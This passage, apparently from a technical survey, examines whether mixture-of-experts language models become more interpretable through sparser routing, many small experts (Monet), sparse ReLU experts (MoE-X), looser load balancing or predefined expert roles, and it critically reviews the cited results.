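Some training choices make the neurons inside experts easier to label, and others make experts divide text more neatly by language. There is less evidence that any of them makes routing a better explanation of the network's decisions. Researchers have tried running a smaller share of the experts for each token, splitting layers into far more experts, balancing the load across experts less strictly, and assigning experts roles in advance.

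### Do sparser models have cleaner neurons?

An expert that runs for only a few tokens sees a narrower range of text, so it may have less need to use one neuron for several unrelated concepts. This could be why Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons identified concepts better inside experts than in ordinary models. Their test had four steps:

1. For each concept, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX syntax, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
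2. In every layer of an ordinary model, and in every expert of an MoE model, they found the neuron whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. For an expert, they used only the tokens that the router had sent to it.
3. They trained a classifier on that neuron's activity using three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest.
4. They kept the best score from anywhere in the model, and repeated the procedure with groups of up to 64 neurons.

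In MoE models, one neuron often identified a concept almost as well as a larger group did, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with a similar total number of parameters, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Among the MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

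However, part of this lead may come from searching through far more neurons in MoE models and from testing each expert only on the tokens sent to it. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" has an F1 score of 2 × 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.95 without using the neuron. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B also receives only about 300 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 75 for the test, compared with about 310 in Mixtral. Smaller tests give noisier scores, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

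These effects probably get stronger as routing gets sparser, so they could explain part of the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B. A fairer comparison would treat ordinary models the same way, by sorting the tokens into as many groups as there are experts and keeping the best group for each concept.

### Evidence from toy models

A network small enough to examine completely doesn't need such a search. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. Each feature was usually zero and independent of the others. Expert $e$ reconstructed the list $x$ as

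$$\hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big),$$

where $W^e$ compresses the list, its transpose expands it again, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes individual features harder to read.

An ordinary network had 20 dimensions to store 100 features, and the MoE versions divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network overlapped its features most, and overlap decreased as the number of experts grew. The ordinary network also reconstructed the features most accurately, although the MoE versions came closer as they gained experts. All three MoE versions ran 20% to 25% of their experts, so the drop in overlap comes from having more and smaller experts rather than from running a smaller share of them. In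 even smaller networks that always ran one expert, adding experts lowered the share that ran, and overlap generally fell there too.

The same study has evidence that a routing decision can be hard to interpret even when the selected expert is easy to interpret. In 100 networks with ten experts each, 387 of the 1,000 experts represented exactly one feature without much overlap. The router selected these experts for 18% of the inputs that contained their feature, compared with 9.6% of all inputs. Other features in the input usually decided the choice. If the feature occurs in 10% of inputs, learning that the router selected the expert raises the probability that the feature is present to only about 19%.

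The networks were tiny and their features artificial, and Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results apply to real models. But the results fit what Lasy and colleagues found in language models, where a mixture of features lies behind each expert's selection. Even if an expert has a clean neuron for every feature, its selection doesn't show which feature was present.

### A quarter of a million experts

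If experts handle mixtures because there are too few of them, a model could have many more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing so many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each one from two parts. In one version, there are 512 first halves and 512 second halves, which give 512 × 512 combinations:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j, \qquad g_{ij} = g^1_i\,g^2_j$$

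Here $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to first half $i$, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to second half $j$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function rather than the sigmoid. The routing weight $g_{ij}$ is the product of two weights, one for each half. Another version splits the experts lengthwise instead.

Suppose the router assigns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two first halves, and 0.5 each to two second halves. The layer then uses all four combinations, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The router can't select two combinations that have no half in common without also selecting the two mixed ones, so some experts run because they share halves with other selected experts.

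Experts often had recognizable themes, such as chemical compounds or US states. One expert responded to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the quality of the descriptions Monet generates for its own experts.

They did test the effect of removing experts. They assigned an expert to one of 14 exam subjects if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. About 32% of the experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model met this threshold, so most were not clearly specialised in one subject, even with 262,144 experts per layer. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points and usually changed accuracy in other subjects by less than 2 points.

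The model's accuracy had little room to fall, because it answered only about 35% of these questions correctly and guessing would give 25%. The engineering test had 145 questions, so its 4.1-point drop amounts to six answers. For comparison, Park and colleagues also removed OLMoE's most active expert for each subject, which harmed other subjects more. But no OLMoE expert had met their rule for a specialist, so they also chose the experts differently in that test.

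The results for programming are stronger. In a Monet model trained on code, removing the experts for one language lowered the share of problems it could solve within 100 attempts:

| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

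The damage is specific to the chosen language, as it was for Swahili in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Park and colleagues removed about three times as many experts for JavaScript as for Python but did less than a third as much damage. The number of experts that favour a language is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. In one example, the model without its Python experts completed a Python function with C-style code, so some of the lost accuracy may come from writing in the wrong language.

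### What Monet costs

Monet performs slightly worse than ordinary models trained on the same text. Across eight tests, the better 4.1-billion-parameter version averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a 3.8-billion-parameter model with the Llama design. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%.

Monet also lacks the usual computational saving of an MoE. An ordinary MoE layer runs only the selected experts, but Monet computes all 512 first halves for every token before combining them. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 8% more computation than its Llama equivalent. To keep the increase from reaching 29%, Monet reuses the same routing weights for four layers in a row instead of calculating them in every layer. A single routing choice therefore controls four sub-networks with different parameters, and a label that fits one may not fit the other three.

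Having more experts also makes the routing record longer. Park and colleagues published sample output with their code for the text "City and County of San Francisco", in which "of" activated 11 experts, "San" activated 70 and "County" activated 102. Even if every expert had a perfect label, someone would have to combine dozens of labels to describe how the model processed one word.

*A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a blog post, describes an attempt to develop Monet further. If the approach succeeds, the model's own experts could serve as a sparse autoencoder, so there would be no need to train one afterwards.

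### Experts with few active neurons

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of experts at eight and makes each expert's activity sparser. Its design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts, so most neurons output exactly zero for a given token. The router sends each token to the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons.

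Running every expert to count its active neurons would waste computation, so the router estimates the share from the average and spread of each expert's weights:

$$P(\text{neuron active}) \approx \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

Here μ and σ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs for this token, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two experts both have σ = 2 but their means are −1 and −2, the estimated share of active neurons is 31% for the first and 16% for the second, so the router ranks the second higher.

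Yang and colleagues first tested MoE-X on chess, where the board position provides known concepts to look for. They trained models on written game moves, then measured how well the best single neuron identified each board property (coverage) and how well the neurons together recovered the whole board (reconstruction). Higher scores are better for both.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
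| Ordinary model (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, split lengthwise | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE model | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Almost all of MoE-X's improvement over the ordinary MoE model comes from the ReLU experts. Adding the new router raised each score by only about 0.01. As in the comparison by Herbst and colleagues, the MoE models may also have benefited from a larger choice of neurons. Their eight experts have 2,048 neurons each, which gives the coverage score 16,384 candidates, compared with 4,096 in the non-MoE model.

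Monet did worse than the ordinary model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because its experts share parts and so can't work independently. The test may also suit Monet poorly, because it scores neurons, while Monet is claimed to be interpretable at the level of whole experts. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that more experts always make a model easier to interpret.

On ordinary text from web pages, MoE-X did worse than a standard MoE model at the smaller size (a perplexity of 19.4 against 18.4) but better at the larger size (14.8 against 15.4). Both models did better than GPT-2, partly because they use more parameters for each token. A language model could label MoE-X's neurons about as accurately as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2.

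An MoE-X routing choice has an unusually clear meaning because the designers specified it. The router's scores correlated negatively with the actual number of active neurons in each expert (stronger than −0.95). But knowing that few neurons would respond to a token doesn't reveal which ones, or what they represent. Finding that out requires looking inside the selected experts.

### Loosening the balance

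Load balancing can force a router to split up tokens that belong together, especially when training calculates the balance over only a few texts. To measure this effect, researchers need data that they already know how to divide sensibly. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. Its small models had 32 experts and selected four for each token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

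Digits, punctuation and many names appear in all eight languages. The team therefore trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, and counted only tokens that it classified correctly and with high confidence. They defined routing purity as

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\max_d\,p_i(d),$$

where $E$ is the number of experts and $p_i(d)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that come from language $d$. Purity is 1 if every expert handles only one language, and 1/8 if every expert handles all eight equally. A second measure, utilization, shows how evenly the router uses the experts. It is $\sum_i \min(f_i, 1/E)$, where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all tokens.

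Suppose two experts split 50 German and 50 Thai tokens. The first gets all the German tokens and 30 Thai ones, and the second gets the other 20 Thai tokens. Their main languages account for 62.5% and 100% of their tokens, so purity is about 0.81. Utilization is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

However, only 70 of the 100 tokens went to an expert that mainly handles their language. Purity is higher than 0.7 because it weights both experts equally, even though the second receives far fewer tokens. So when training balances the load across experts less strictly, some of the gain in purity could come from experts that hardly ever run.

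Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of the model. When they balanced the experts within each sequence of 8,192 tokens, all in one language, weaker balancing raised purity but lowered utilization by a similar amount. Balancing over up to 64 sequences at once allowed both to be high. The number of sequences affected the results much more than the choice among the four balancing methods they compared. Skipping tokens when an expert has received too many, which is a common practice, prevented the router from reaching the highest purity.

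Among these models, those with purer routing also predicted text better. In a larger, 9.6-billion-parameter model, balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 improved prediction while the experts were still used about equally. Falke and colleagues attribute this improvement to greater specialisation. That is plausible, but they could not calculate the larger model's purity because its training text had no clear division into subjects.

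The languages were deliberately easy to tell apart, often from a single character. A router can reach high purity on this test by recognizing scripts, so the results don't show that looser balancing would produce a separate expert for medicine or law. In models with several MoE layers, purity was low in the first layer and highest in the last, regardless of the balancing.

### Giving experts human categories

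Routing would be easier to label if people decided in advance which inputs each expert receives. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) compares two versions of a network that compresses small sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, then uses one expert to redraw each sketch. One version trained the router to follow the five labels, and the other let it find its own groups.

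The best self-organized version used seven experts and had a redrawing error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for the labelled version. Its two extra experts may explain some of the difference. The groups it found often differed from the human categories. Cats drawn as a round face went to an expert that mostly drew faces, and a version with 23 experts had separate experts for pencils at different angles. These groups suit the task because redrawing a sketch depends on its lines rather than its label.

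Nikolic and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict the chosen expert from the compressed sketch with 93.4% accuracy, but the human label with only 85.1%. They take this as evidence that the learned groups are more natural. However, the router calculates its choice from the same sketch, while the labels come from outside the model, so the choice should be easier to predict even if the learned groups are no more natural.

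Human categories did help in the Wikipedia models, but only when applied to some tokens. Falke and colleagues trained versions in which each language had four reserved experts. Forcing every token to use its language's experts gave worse predictions than letting the router learn freely. When they forced only the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language, predictions were better than with any learned router they tested.

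In that best version, the label "Thai expert" describes only part of what the expert receives. If the router spreads the other half of the tokens evenly, about half of what a Thai expert processes will be digits, punctuation, names and other tokens from all eight languages. The label also doesn't describe what the expert does with the Thai tokens, such as whether it completes words or recalls facts about Thailand.

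A forced choice also doesn't reveal the model's own reasons. If a rule sends every clearly Thai token to Thai experts, the routing reveals the language only because the researchers supplied it. Matching a control signal to human categories doesn't guarantee better predictions either, as Du and colleagues found when they trained forget gates to follow linguists' sentence trees.

Experts can also lose roles that training doesn't enforce. In one toy experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each of four experts first received five of the 20 features, then trained the network normally. When one expert started with the five most important features, it represented four of them cleanly after training, while the other three experts represented none of their assigned features cleanly. When the researchers assigned the features at random, each expert cleanly represented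 only the most important one or few of its original five. A label based on an expert's starting role would therefore list several features that the trained expert had mixed with others or dropped.
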